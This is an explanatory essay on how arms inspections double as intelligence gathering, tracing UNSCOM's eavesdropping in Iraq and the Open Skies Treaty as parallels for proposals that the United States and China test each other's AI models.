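# When inspections gather intelligence: UNSCOM in Iraq, the Open Skies Treaty and the testing of rivals' AI systems

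## The two inspection regimes and the idea of rival states testing each other's AI

In an arms inspection, outsiders check whether a state is keeping a promise about its weapons. They may walk through a factory, photograph an airfield from above or read a ministry's files. The rules they work under make up an inspection regime, which the inspected state may have agreed to or a victor may have imposed. All such regimes share the difficulty that inspectors also see things near what they came to inspect.

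Both the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) and the Open Skies Treaty ran into the difficulty that inspections can also gather intelligence. The UN set up UNSCOM in 1991 to disarm Iraq and closed it in 1999, and accusations spread that US intelligence had eavesdropped through it. Members of the Open Skies Treaty photographed one another's territory from unarmed aircraft, but the United States and then Russia left the treaty. Researchers have begun to ask how far rival states, chiefly the United States and China, could cooperate on the safety of artificial intelligence. One possibility is that each would test the other's systems for dangerous abilities. The two earlier cases are relevant to this idea because a tester with access to a rival's best model is in much the same position as an inspector inside a rival's missile base.

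Suppose inspectors visit such a base to look for banned missiles. They need to know whether the missiles are there or were there recently, and perhaps whether the workshops could build more. This is compliance information, which an inspector needs to judge whether the state is keeping the rule. On the way to the missile shed, the inspectors also pass the guard posts, see which air-defence battery covers the road and hear what kind of radio the sentries use. These details are irrelevant to the missiles but would help somebody plan an air strike. They are collateral information, which means anything else an inspector learns, by accident or by design.

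The same fact can be useful for both verification and intelligence. Tucker (1996), who served as an UNSCOM inspector, recounts in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that Iraq at first admitted to only ten scientists in its pre-war germ-weapons programme. The inspectors noticed that the list had top officials and technical staff but hardly any middle managers, and concluded that Iraq was hiding people. They eventually found that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had worked on the programme. UNSCOM needed those names to establish the programme's size. A foreign intelligence service would have wanted them too, as a list of people to recruit or watch.

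### UNSCOM: inspection as a condition of defeat

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition drove its army out in February 1991. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council set the terms of a permanent ceasefire in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The resolution created UNSCOM to deal with the chemical, biological and missile programmes. It gave responsibility for the nuclear programme to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, with UNSCOM assisting.

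The Council also tied sanctions relief to the inspectors' findings. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections, the trade sanctions imposed after the invasion would stay until Iraq had disarmed, and the Council would review them every 60 days. In principle, a clean report from UNSCOM would let Iraq sell oil freely again. The link weakened in 1997, when the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington opposed lifting the sanctions automatically even after disarmament. The Arms Control Association judges that this removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate.

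Resolution 687 left open what the inspectors could do. UN officials wrote the detailed rules and sent them to Baghdad on 6 May 1991 as a proposed exchange of letters. Iraq rejected them as an infringement of its sovereignty, then accepted them eight days later under heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of renewed war. According to Tucker, inspectors could go without notice to any site in the country, declared or not, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could also demand and keep documents, take photographs, interview staff, collect samples for laboratory analysis, install remote-controlled monitoring equipment and survey the country from the air. Tucker calls this the most intrusive international inspection regime anyone had ever put into practice.

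Iraq obstructed the inspections from the start, moving prohibited items away from some sites and closing other sites to the inspectors. The Council responded in August 1991 with Resolution 707, which demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access". In October it approved plans for long-term monitoring in Resolution 715, so that Iraq could not secretly rebuild what it had given up. Iraq refused to accept those plans until November 1993. Once the system was running, UNSCOM staff in a former Baghdad hotel used closed-circuit video to watch dozens of factories that could serve either ordinary industry or a weapons programme.

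In Tucker's description of a typical surprise visit, the team first studied a site map that analysts had drawn from overhead photographs. It then travelled by road or helicopter along a roundabout route so that the Iraqi escorts who accompanied every visit would not guess the target until the last moment. On arrival, the inspectors usually ordered the workers to stay until the search was over, while helicopters hovered above the perimeter to watch for anyone removing equipment. The team searched the buildings, questioned the staff and, at some chemical and biological plants, took samples.

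UNSCOM had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but it needed to know where to look. Iraq's declarations were incomplete and misleading, so UNSCOM circulated them to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with intelligence on sites that Iraq had left out. A few supplied satellite photographs and reports from defectors. The United States also lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, which began regular flights over Iraq in September 1991. Before each flight UNSCOM told Washington which places it wanted to photograph, so the United States always knew where the commission was looking. UNSCOM's analysts received the developed film afterwards, which made the commission less dependent on what governments chose to show it.

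Most of UNSCOM's inspectors also came from governments. They were seconded, meaning that they were lent to the commission but stayed on a national government's payroll. Ten countries supplied most of them, usually for a mission of a few weeks. Many came from national defence laboratories, because few people outside a weapons programme can recognise the traces of one. While on mission, they had the legal immunities of UN civil servants and were under orders not to seek or accept instructions from any government. Tucker, who is sympathetic to the commission, concedes that national interests still shaped many inspectors' thinking, "if only unconsciously".

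### Open Skies: inspection by mutual consent

The second regime, Open Skies, began as a proposal between equals. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them, so that neither need fear a surprise attack. The Soviet leadership refused, and Nikita Khrushchev dismissed the idea as espionage. The objection had some substance, because Moscow could already learn a great deal about the United States from maps, newspapers and public budgets, while secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's few military advantages. The Soviet side therefore stood to lose far more from mutual flights.

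In 1956 the United States began flying U-2s over Soviet territory without permission. This was unilateral monitoring, which means watching another state without its cooperation, and satellites soon took over much of the work. Unilateral monitoring also produces signals intelligence, which is information obtained by intercepting radio, telephone or other electronic transmissions. Unilateral monitoring sets the baseline for any inspection regime, because an inspection gives away only what the other side could not already see or hear from outside.

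When President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's proposal in May 1989, the superpowers had been photographing each other from orbit for decades. The argument for flights was now more that they would build confidence and give a view to the many European states that had no satellites. The members of NATO and of the dissolving Warsaw Pact negotiated the treaty and signed it in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. Ratification was slow, especially in Russia and Belarus, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1 January 2002. Thirty-four states eventually joined.

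Under the Open Skies Treaty, a state that wanted to send unarmed observation flights over another member's territory had to accept them over its own. The host could inspect the visiting aircraft beforehand to make sure that it was unarmed and carried only the agreed sensors, within the agreed limits on detail, or it could insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite these rules as a model for AI because the members settled in advance what a visitor could find out.

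Iraq could not lawfully refuse UNSCOM's inspections, whereas states could decline to join the Open Skies Treaty, bargain over the equipment or leave. Neither the United States nor China is in the position of Iraq in 1991, so any testing between them would require consent, and Tucker thought that no negotiated regime could be nearly as intrusive as the Iraqi one. UNSCOM is still the closer parallel in terms of where the experts work. The people able to test a frontier AI system mostly work for governments or for the companies that compete to build such systems, much as the people who could recognise a weapons plant worked for defence laboratories.

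### What testing a rival's AI could mean

The phrase covers arrangements that differ a great deal in what the tester gets to touch. Much depends on the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever holds a copy of them can run the model. From the least access to the most, the main possibilities are these:

- Testers query a model that the rival's developer has already released, or download it if the developer has published the weights. This needs no treaty and is really a form of unilateral monitoring.
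- The developer lets foreign testers question an unreleased model over a connection that it controls. They see answers and never hold the weights.
- The developer also allows elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do. It might, for example, provide a version that does not refuse dangerous requests.
- Testers examine the weights of an unreleased model directly, on the developer's premises or, at the extreme, from a copy they take home.

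Two related ideas often come up in discussions of rival states testing each other's AI. A state could test its own models and give its rival a way to check that the reported results are accurate, which Bucknall and colleagues call a verifiable audit. Or inspectors could visit data centres to confirm how much computing power is there, without testing any models. Bucknall and colleagues note that even these visits might reveal what security systems the building has and where the hardware is vulnerable.

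Bucknall and colleagues distinguish verification, which confirms or refutes an existing claim, from evaluation, which uncovers something about a system that nobody has yet stated. Checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset is verification, while finding out what data went into the model is evaluation. A claim limits what an inspector needs to see, but an open search for dangerous abilities has no such limit. The researchers consider evaluations a harder area for cooperation between rivals than research on verification, though they do not advise against trying. The joint testing exercises they cite were between the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies of allied states.

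Rival states have often cooperated on dangers that neither could manage alone, and AI may be another. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons were harder to set off by mistake, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything about the warheads. An AI system built in one country can likewise do harm in another, for instance by helping criminals break into computer networks, and the second country has little reason to take the developer's word that the system is safe. Testing might also calm fears about what the other side has built. If the two governments ever agreed to limit what their models may do, they would need a way to check compliance.

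### Where the US–China talks stand

Official talks have not gone that far. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their leaders agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations at the Beijing summit of May 2026 discussed a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, also insisted that America had to keep its lead.

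In September 2026 the United States and China announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both governments' wording, which differs mainly in the name. Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Shortly before the announcement, Bessent had asked for more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials argue safety talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. They treat this insight, which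 would be called collateral information in an inspection, as a reason to take part.

Bessent came closer to the subject of testing on 10 November, when he said he expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging testing methods involves much less than exchanging access, since each state could learn how the other runs its tests and still test only its own models. Neither this statement nor the September announcement provides for one side to examine the other's systems.

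Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reports Trump as saying that they had discussed superintelligence, but without going into a specific definition. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says the leaders also agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side had explained by late November how that would work. Testing a model would not settle this, because the promise concerns how armed forces make decisions, and a model's answers reveal little about that. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at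 the G20 summit in Miami.

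## How UNSCOM inspections came to carry eavesdropping equipment

### What UNSCOM took from governments and what they got in return

The Security Council assumed that Iraq would declare its weapons and that inspectors would only have to check the list, so UNSCOM had no intelligence service. Once Iraq began hiding equipment, the inspectors needed governments' help to find it.

An episode in June 1991 set the pattern for cooperation between the inspectors and US intelligence. Iraqi guards kept a UN nuclear team out of a military site for three days. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors’ Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* recounts that a US satellite meanwhile photographed cranes lifting giant discs out of the sand and trucks taking them to another camp six miles away. Washington sent a coded message to the team's American leader, David Kay, through the inspectors' base in Bahrain. Kay's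 team forced its way to the second camp and photographed the discs, which were 40-ton magnets for enriching uranium and the first solid proof that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. Kay said the find led the intelligence agencies to trust the inspectors, and the agencies were now giving raw data to people without security clearances.

In September 1991 UNSCOM recruited Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, to set up a small office in New York that would analyze the information governments sent. In an interview with Sutterlin (1998), *Scott Ritter*, he recalled that the office began by sorting and storing U-2 prints. American analysts had already studied the film, but they focused on particular buildings, while UNSCOM was trying to track items that Iraq moved by truck. UNSCOM therefore brought in photo interpreters from other countries, and in 1995 it began taking the film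 to Israel with Washington's approval. The US controlled satellite pictures more strictly. Its officials let inspectors study the pictures and then took them back. At first they showed them only to Americans, until Ritter and his colleagues threatened to do without US briefings.

Those briefings took place in Bahrain at an office called Gateway, which the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia had created. Inspectors went there to receive secret information before a mission and to answer questions after it. Analysts from the four governments studied their answers and sent conclusions back to UNSCOM. Each mission therefore also gave those governments first-hand reports from inside Iraqi installations.

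Kay insisted in 1992 that, apart from the technicians whom intelligence agencies lent to the teams, information flowed only from the agencies to the inspectors. This is hard to reconcile with the debriefings at Gateway or with his own team's actions in September 1991. While Iraqi forces held the team in a Baghdad car park for four days, it reported its findings to the US State Department by satellite telephone, and the UN later apologised.

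Other governments benefited too. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who became UNSCOM's chairman in 1997, said in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM* (Scoblic, 1999) that members of his staff had leaked assessments to their home governments, and that he was not talking about Americans. In *Richard Butler*, an interview with the US documentary series Frontline, he took it for granted that governments questioned their experts when they came home, although every expert had signed an agreement not to pass information to unauthorised people. Israel gained access to American aerial photographs in return for its help, because UNSCOM brought the film there, as the Washington Post reporter Barton Gellman pointed out in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* (1999).

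Ritter's own employment shows how unclear the division between UNSCOM and the US government was. The UN paid him until February 1994. When he returned in July 1995 to run the work with Israel, UN staffing rules prevented the commission from hiring him, so the US Department of Defense paid him on a contract renewable every six months. Although he was now a seconded inspector, he repeatedly quarrelled with US agencies over UNSCOM's independence.

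Iraq was spying on the inspectors all this time. As early as June 1992, The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) blamed "lies and bugging" in its subtitle for keeping Iraq's weapons hidden. The Iraqi embassy in Bahrain stood across a lagoon from Gateway, and Ritter told Sutterlin that Russian, French and Chinese inspectors described Gateway to their governments, which told Baghdad. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999) reported that UN officials also suspected Iraqis assigned to the United Nations of reporting on the inspectors' movements. Butler assumed that Iraq was trying to overhear UNSCOM's conversations and read its papers, and he estimated that Iraq had ten people working against every inspector in the field. Surprise inspections were useless if Iraq knew about them beforehand, and the teams kept arriving at empty buildings. Listening to the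 people who cleared the buildings was one way to find out why.

### Hussein Kamel's defection and the shared radio network

In August 1995 General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, fled to Jordan. He had commanded the Special Security Organization, which guarded the president. Kamel said the Iraqi leadership had ordered its people to conceal everything from the start, and that they had hidden information and destroyed files on the nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. UNSCOM followed up what he said about a plant at Al Hakam, found fermenters for producing anthrax there and later blew the plant up.

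According to Time's *Bugging Saddam* (1999), Kamel also told the CIA that the Special Security Organization and the Special Republican Guard ran the concealment system. These units also protected Saddam and his palaces, so UNSCOM could no longer treat the search for weapons and his personal security as separate matters. Butler later acknowledged that the search had taken the inspectors closer and closer to the elite guard.

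In a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, which Klevnas reproduces in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*, Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman cited US and UN officials who said that the Iraqi units used the same encrypted radio frequencies for hiding weapons work and for protecting the president. Penetrating one operation was therefore tantamount to penetrating the other, according to these officials. Anyone recording the network to collect compliance information, such as an order to clear a laboratory before the inspectors arrived, was also liable to pick up collateral information that was very dangerous to the president, such as where he would sleep.

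Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired UNSCOM from 1991 to 1997, understood this. He said he told members of the Security Council about it in early 1997, including that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. By then the recording had been under way for about a year.

### The interception that UNSCOM approved

The plan grew out of UNSCOM's contacts with Israel. Israel had been sending Washington information meant for UNSCOM, but US rules forbade passing on another country's intelligence unless American sources could confirm it. Ritter said the material piled up in Washington. In October 1994 Ekéus let him go to Israel with a Russian and a German colleague, after warning, in Ritter's recollection, "If this gets out, we're dead." They met the head of Israeli military intelligence and asked for a much closer partnership. The Israelis turned down some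 requests as too dangerous but agreed to help plan operations, and the two sides used the U-2 film as the official reason for working together.

On a visit in 1995, Ritter proposed that Israeli intelligence supply scanners, radio receivers that search across frequencies for active signals. The scanners were ordinary commercial models that inspectors could carry into Iraq along with recorders. In 1996 Ekéus approved what UNSCOM called "special collection missions", which Lynch says began that February.

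The inspectors carried the equipment in backpacks, according to Time. They worked out which frequencies the Iraqi security units used, then recorded the traffic on digital tape. Because much of it was in code, couriers took the tapes to analysts in Israel, Britain and the United States, who deciphered and translated them. The tapes contained warnings to weapons facilities that inspectors were coming, and instructions to hide things.

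These warnings arrived far too late to help with the inspection that had prompted them. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that the inspectors could never hear the conversations in real time, and that the tapes were valuable for showing how Iraq's concealment worked. Lynch's sources described more immediate eavesdropping, with inspectors in their Baghdad headquarters listening to radios, mobile phones and walkie-talkies. Both accounts could be right if the inspectors could hear some unscrambled conversations but had to send the coded ones abroad.

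Ritter combined the recordings with inspections designed to provoke a reaction, a campaign he called "Shake the Tree". His team arrived unannounced at a sensitive site while a U-2 photographed the area from above to spot vehicles leaving in a hurry, and inspectors with scanners recorded the radio traffic the visit triggered. Ritter told Frontline that CIA officers helped plan these operations. Their leader, whom he called "Moe Dobbs", came from the part of the agency that handles paramilitary work. Ritter said that Ekéus knew this but that he and Ekéus did not discuss it.

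Accounts differ on who supplied the scanners. Lippman and Gellman write that Ritter asked Israel for them, while Lynch's sources said the United States provided them and Frontline credits the CIA. The sources also disagree about which Israeli agency took part. Time names Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, but Ritter describes dealing with military intelligence, and Lippman and Gellman write that Unit 8200, which is part of military intelligence, did the decoding.

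UNSCOM had some safeguards for the collateral information. Ekéus said that inspectors signed a contract promising never to reveal what they found to their governments or to the public. Ritter said that when his team came across anything about Saddam's personal safety, "we would dump it". But these safeguards could bind only UNSCOM's own people, and analysts working for three governments hostile to Saddam had already listened to the tapes.

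### Washington takes over in March 1998

In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with automatic monitors arranged by its signals intelligence agency, the National Security Agency (NSA). These "black boxes" tracked only the frequencies that interested the NSA. They passed the signals to a satellite link in a neighbouring country, which sent them to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Time reported that computers there searched the conversations for key words.

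US officials gave safety as the reason for the change. They said that Ekéus and Butler had worried about what would happen if the Iraqis caught an inspector with a hidden scanner, and a fixed device put nobody at risk. Time adds that the British were tired of working through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, 99% of it useless. Ritter, however, accused Washington of pressing Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it alone would have the intelligence. He told Vest and Madsen (1999), in *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, that the British left because the Americans would not explain how they meant to use the data. A British intelligence officer told Vest and Madsen that another reason was lingering anger that the NSA had broken a UN code used by British and French peacekeepers in Bosnia.

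Several of these motives may have applied at once. The danger to inspectors was real and a good reason to automate the equipment, but it does not explain why only the United States should receive the recordings.

It also does not explain the new rules on who could read them. Washington allowed only Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results. It shut out Ritter because he had married a Russian and because the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Unit 8200 had returned complete transcripts, but the NSA sent Butler and Duelfer only "tear line" versions, which contain the part of a secret report that an agency is willing to share. The Irish Times' *UN must `act firmly' on US spy charges* reported a similar account from The Wall Street Journal's sources, who said the device sent its data to the NSA, which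 relayed some of it back to UNSCOM.

US officials maintained that UNSCOM received everything relevant to its work, but UNSCOM had no way to check. Some of its officials believed that the NSA was deliberately slow to decode and return material, to hide how good the system was. Their suspicions became so strong that US officials arranged for them to visit Fort Meade and inspect the raw intercepts. Ritter said that by the time he resigned in August 1998, the United States had not given UNSCOM's operation a single briefing on the data. US officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM. Only Butler and Duelfer could see the transcripts, so Ritter may have been describing his own position accurately without knowing what they received.

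Vest and Madsen also report, again citing Ritter, that the United States insisted that a foreigner with an American security clearance operate the equipment. UNSCOM borrowed a specialist from Australia, who arrived in Baghdad in July 1998. In early August he told Ritter privately that the system was collecting a huge volume of data and that nobody would tell him whether any of it was useful. He said that, in his experience, this was a massive intelligence operation and not what UNSCOM was supposed to be doing. Ritter's account is second-hand and he had a grievance, but it is consistent with what US officials disclosed about who controlled the system.

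Press reports differed on who installed the devices. Time wrote that agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and hid them in everyday objects. The New York Times, as Vest and Madsen summarise it, reported that a single CIA spy set up one automatic device. Vest and Madsen suspected a joint CIA and NSA unit called the Special Collection Service, largely because it specialised in close-range bugging. It is also unclear whether the eavesdropping ended when the inspectors left in December 1998. Time reported that the inspectors took the devices out in their baggage, but Lippman and Gellman saw signs that the monitoring had continued.

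Butler's statements are hard to reconcile with the officials' account. According to Lynch, Ritter said that Butler approved the American takeover, while Butler said it was completely false that he had handed such a function to the Americans. Butler later told Scoblic that he was not aware of the NSA or any similar agency using UNSCOM to listen to Saddam's private traffic, and that he would not have approved it. Yet US officials had named him as one of the two people who received the NSA's transcripts. He may have been distinguishing help he had accepted to find weapons from eavesdropping for some other purpose. He also said that he had reduced UNSCOM's use of intelligence help during 1998 and had refused some proposals because they could have compromised its integrity.

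### The antennas hidden in the camera system

On 2 March 1999, The Washington Post reported a separate operation, in which US intelligence had hidden antennas in the equipment that served UNSCOM's factory cameras. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) counts 30 of these cameras, at seven suspected chemical and biological plants, in a system that the UN installed in 1995. Gellman told Frontline that the cameras originally recorded on tape, and that somebody from UNSCOM had to drive out periodically to collect the tapes and change the batteries. UNSCOM wanted to watch the pictures live, and the United States offered to build a chain of radio relay towers to carry them to Baghdad.

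Gellman said that some of the technicians who installed the relays were covert operatives, and that they built in a hidden antenna that could pick up microwave communications. Microwave links carry calls and data in narrow beams between fixed points, so a listener usually has to be near the beam. A former NSA employee told Vest and Madsen that ground equipment had advantages over satellites for this work, because a weak signal may not travel far and a satellite takes in far too much at once. The relay towers would have put American receivers in places the United States could not easily monitor on its own.

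Springer writes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that the antennas were installed in 1996 to intercept transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, citing the Post's report, adds that the spying lasted three years, that the agents also rigged UNSCOM's office space, and that at least two other technicians whom Washington lent to run the cameras were CIA employees. Springer says the antennas differed from the radio interception in two critical ways, because UNSCOM did not know about them and the information they collected had nothing to do with banned weapons.

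The evidence for this operation is weaker than for the radio interception. The Post relied on documents and unnamed officials. Butler, Ekéus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, denied having known of any such operation. Ekéus called it "a fatal lack of judgment" by those who had ordered it. He evidently believed the report, but he did not claim to have his own evidence. Butler told Scoblic that people had "credibly argued" that the Americans might have added an extra circuit to equipment they supplied, and that he could not know what others had done behind his back.

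The US government neither confirmed the story nor flatly denied it. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Barry Toiv and David Leavy* (1999), held on the day the story appeared, a reporter asked whether Americans working under UNSCOM had given it one report and sent Washington a fuller one. Leavy answered that the United States had briefed the "appropriate UNSCOM officials". He would not say whether these included Butler or whether the briefings covered everything. He said the article contained some inaccuracies but declined to name any. Governments often refuse to discuss intelligence whether a story is true or false, so his answers do not show whether this one was true.

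| | Radio interception, 1996–98 | Hidden antennas, reported in March 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it | Ekéus in 1996; Butler's part in the 1998 takeover is disputed | US officials; UNSCOM's chairmen say they did not |
| Who knew | UNSCOM's leaders and a few inspectors; Ekéus says he alerted Security Council members to the risk in 1997 | Reportedly nobody at UNSCOM except the American operatives |
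| Target | Coded radio of the units that hid weapons and guarded Saddam | Microwave links between army commanders and their forces |
| Who controlled the data | UNSCOM ran the collection until March 1998, with three governments decoding; then the United States alone | The United States |
| Use to UNSCOM | Showed how concealment worked; only partial transcripts after March 1998 | None reported |
| Quality of the evidence | Good: US officials confirmed it, mostly without giving their names, and Ekéus and Ritter spoke openly about parts of it | Moderate: unnamed officials and documents; no official confirmation |

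### Was the extra intelligence a by-product?

US officials defended the radio interception by saying that anything Washington learned about Saddam's guards was a by-product of the search for weapons. One intelligence official asked *Time* whether Americans who happened to overhear something interesting were supposed to put their fingers in their ears. Lippman and Goshko (1999), in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*, quote a carefully worded statement by the State Department spokesman, James Rubin, that to his understanding the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". They observe that this did not rule out an operation meant to find weapons that also produced information Washington could use for its own ends.

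For 1996 and 1997 the defence is reasonable. Iraq was hiding things from the inspectors, the units that hid them also guarded the president, and the inspectors could not record messages about the hiding without also recording messages about the president's security. UNSCOM's chairman had approved the work and, by his account, warned Council members of this side effect.

It is less convincing for 1998. From March the NSA chose the frequencies, kept the recordings and decided what UNSCOM would see. Officials admitted that Washington held back material that might help it destabilise Saddam, and that the devices had picked up details about possible bombing targets. Washington may have been unable to avoid collecting this material, but it could have chosen not to keep it. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that the material had been of little value against the Iraqi government, and one told Time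 that it had helped "only moderately". That may be true, but an Iraqi security officer would have cared more about who was listening than about how much the United States gained.

If the Post's account is right, the defence fails altogether for the hidden antennas, because the paper reported that UNSCOM got no benefit from the operation. A defender could argue that army communications had some bearing on disarmament, since Iraq used military vehicles to move things out of the inspectors' way. Butler described U-2 photographs of about 100 heavy trucks with Republican Guard markings, gathered in empty desert after inspectors had forced them out of hiding. But in that case somebody should have passed the relevant messages to UNSCOM. Leavy assured CBS News that no intelligence gathered to support UNSCOM had gone towards changing the regime in Baghdad, but that would not cover equipment that gathered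 nothing for UNSCOM.

Officials also pointed out that the Council's resolutions required every state to assist the commission. This is a fair answer to objections to the loan of scanners, code-breakers or a U-2, but it is much harder to call something assistance when UNSCOM had not asked for it and did not know about it.

### Ritter's further allegations

After he resigned, Ritter made accusations that went well beyond the interception. According to a New York Times report summarised by CBS News, he wrote in the proofs of a book he was about to publish in 1999 that the CIA had placed paramilitary officers on inspection teams. One team that included nine CIA officials was in Iraq during an attempted coup against Saddam in June 1996, and Ritter suggested that the team might have orchestrated it. The New York Times noted that he did not offer proof of all his claims.

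Part of this has support from officials, who told Lippman and Gellman that intelligence agents from several countries, including the United States, had served on inspection teams. The officials insisted, however, that no American reported to Washington outside UNSCOM's channels. The link to the coup remains an allegation. Vest and Madsen's account of the plot, which draws on *Out of the Ashes*, a history by Andrew and Patrick Cockburn, does not depend on inspectors. Iraqi agents had captured an encrypted satellite device that the CIA had given the plotters, and after the arrests they used it to tell the CIA's team in Jordan that the plot had failed. People on the inspection team may still have played a part, but their presence in Iraq at the time is not evidence that they did.

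Ritter also believed that the United States had used his inspections to choose targets for the four days of American and British air strikes in December 1998. He pointed to a barracks in Tikrit where bombs had hit the sleeping quarters of the commander and Saddam's bodyguards, and said that only his team could have known the layout. Butler told Frontline that he strongly doubted this because the Pentagon had a vast amount of other information, but he said neither he nor Ritter could be certain.

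Ritter's reliability is a problem throughout. Butler told Scoblic that Ritter had described a meeting in Bahrain between Butler and Madeleine Albright that never took place, and Kay doubted that events had unfolded as Ritter described them. Ritter did not back down, and Democracy Now!'s *Scott Ritter on the Untold Story* (2005) describes a later book in which he accused the CIA of manipulating and sabotaging the UN's work. Much of what he said about the radio interception proved correct, and in January 1999 US officials confirmed the use of UNSCOM-linked intelligence, which they had previously denied. But he could also understate the spying. In February 1999 he assured Vest and Madsen that no American spies could have worked under UNSCOM cover in Baghdad before his resignation without his knowledge, but within days the Post's report on the hidden antennas described such an operation.

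## How suspected and exposed spying affected inspections in Iraq

### Why Iraq obstructed the inspectors

After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq no longer had the weapons they were looking for. Saddam's government had secretly destroyed most of its undeclared stocks in 1991. In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) quotes a later CIA review which concluded that major concealment operations had ended in 1995. Yet Iraqi officials kept turning inspectors away until 1998. Scholars still disagree about why, although they have unusually good evidence, because Saddam taped his meetings and American troops captured several thousand hours of the recordings.

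Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, argues that in the late 1990s Saddam was trying to stay alive and in power. On the tapes, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Nearly all the sites Iraq blocked were places where this worry made sense, chiefly the presidential palaces and the premises of the Special Security Organization. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so UNSCOM had good reason to search them, but Saddam also lived in them. The United States was meanwhile helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and knowing the layout of the rooms or the guards' routine would have helped them.

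Iraq suspected espionage from the beginning. Braut-Hegghammer (2023), in *Cheaters Dilemma*, a seminar talk based on captured records and the private papers of Iraqi officials, recounts that the authorities worried about intelligence services tapping into systems that the inspectors set up. By early 1998 at the latest, Iraq knew that UNSCOM was working with Israel, because it had listened to the commission's supposedly secure telephone calls and obtained copies of its faxes. An analysis by the Washington Institute, a US think tank, written while UNSCOM was still at work, noted that Saddam wanted to stop the commission from learning how his security organisations functioned, but also assumed that he still had weapons to protect.

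The best-known alternative explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. It draws heavily on what he told the FBI after his capture in December 2003. *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI* (Battle, 2009) counts 20 formal interviews and at least five less formal conversations. The Spokesman-Review quotes agent George Piro's notes on the conversation of 11 June 2004, which describe the threat from Iran as "the major factor" in Saddam's refusal to let inspectors return. Fox News' *FBI Interviews Saddam Bluffed About WMD Out of Fear of Iran* treats this as evidence of a bluff. But the same notes give a different reason, that the inspectors would have "directly identified to the Iranians where to inflict maximum damage to Iraq". Saddam could have feared that collateral information would reach an enemy whether or not Iran believed he had the weapons. He was also explaining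 why he kept inspectors out after 1998, so his account is weaker evidence about the years before.

Pauly found no new evidence in the recordings for the idea that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. At a meeting shortly before the final break with the inspectors, Saddam assured his colleagues that Iraq had nothing left, "not even one screw", and worried that they might think otherwise. Braut-Hegghammer traces the bluff explanation to UN inspectors who suggested it in 1992, long before outsiders could read the regime's records.

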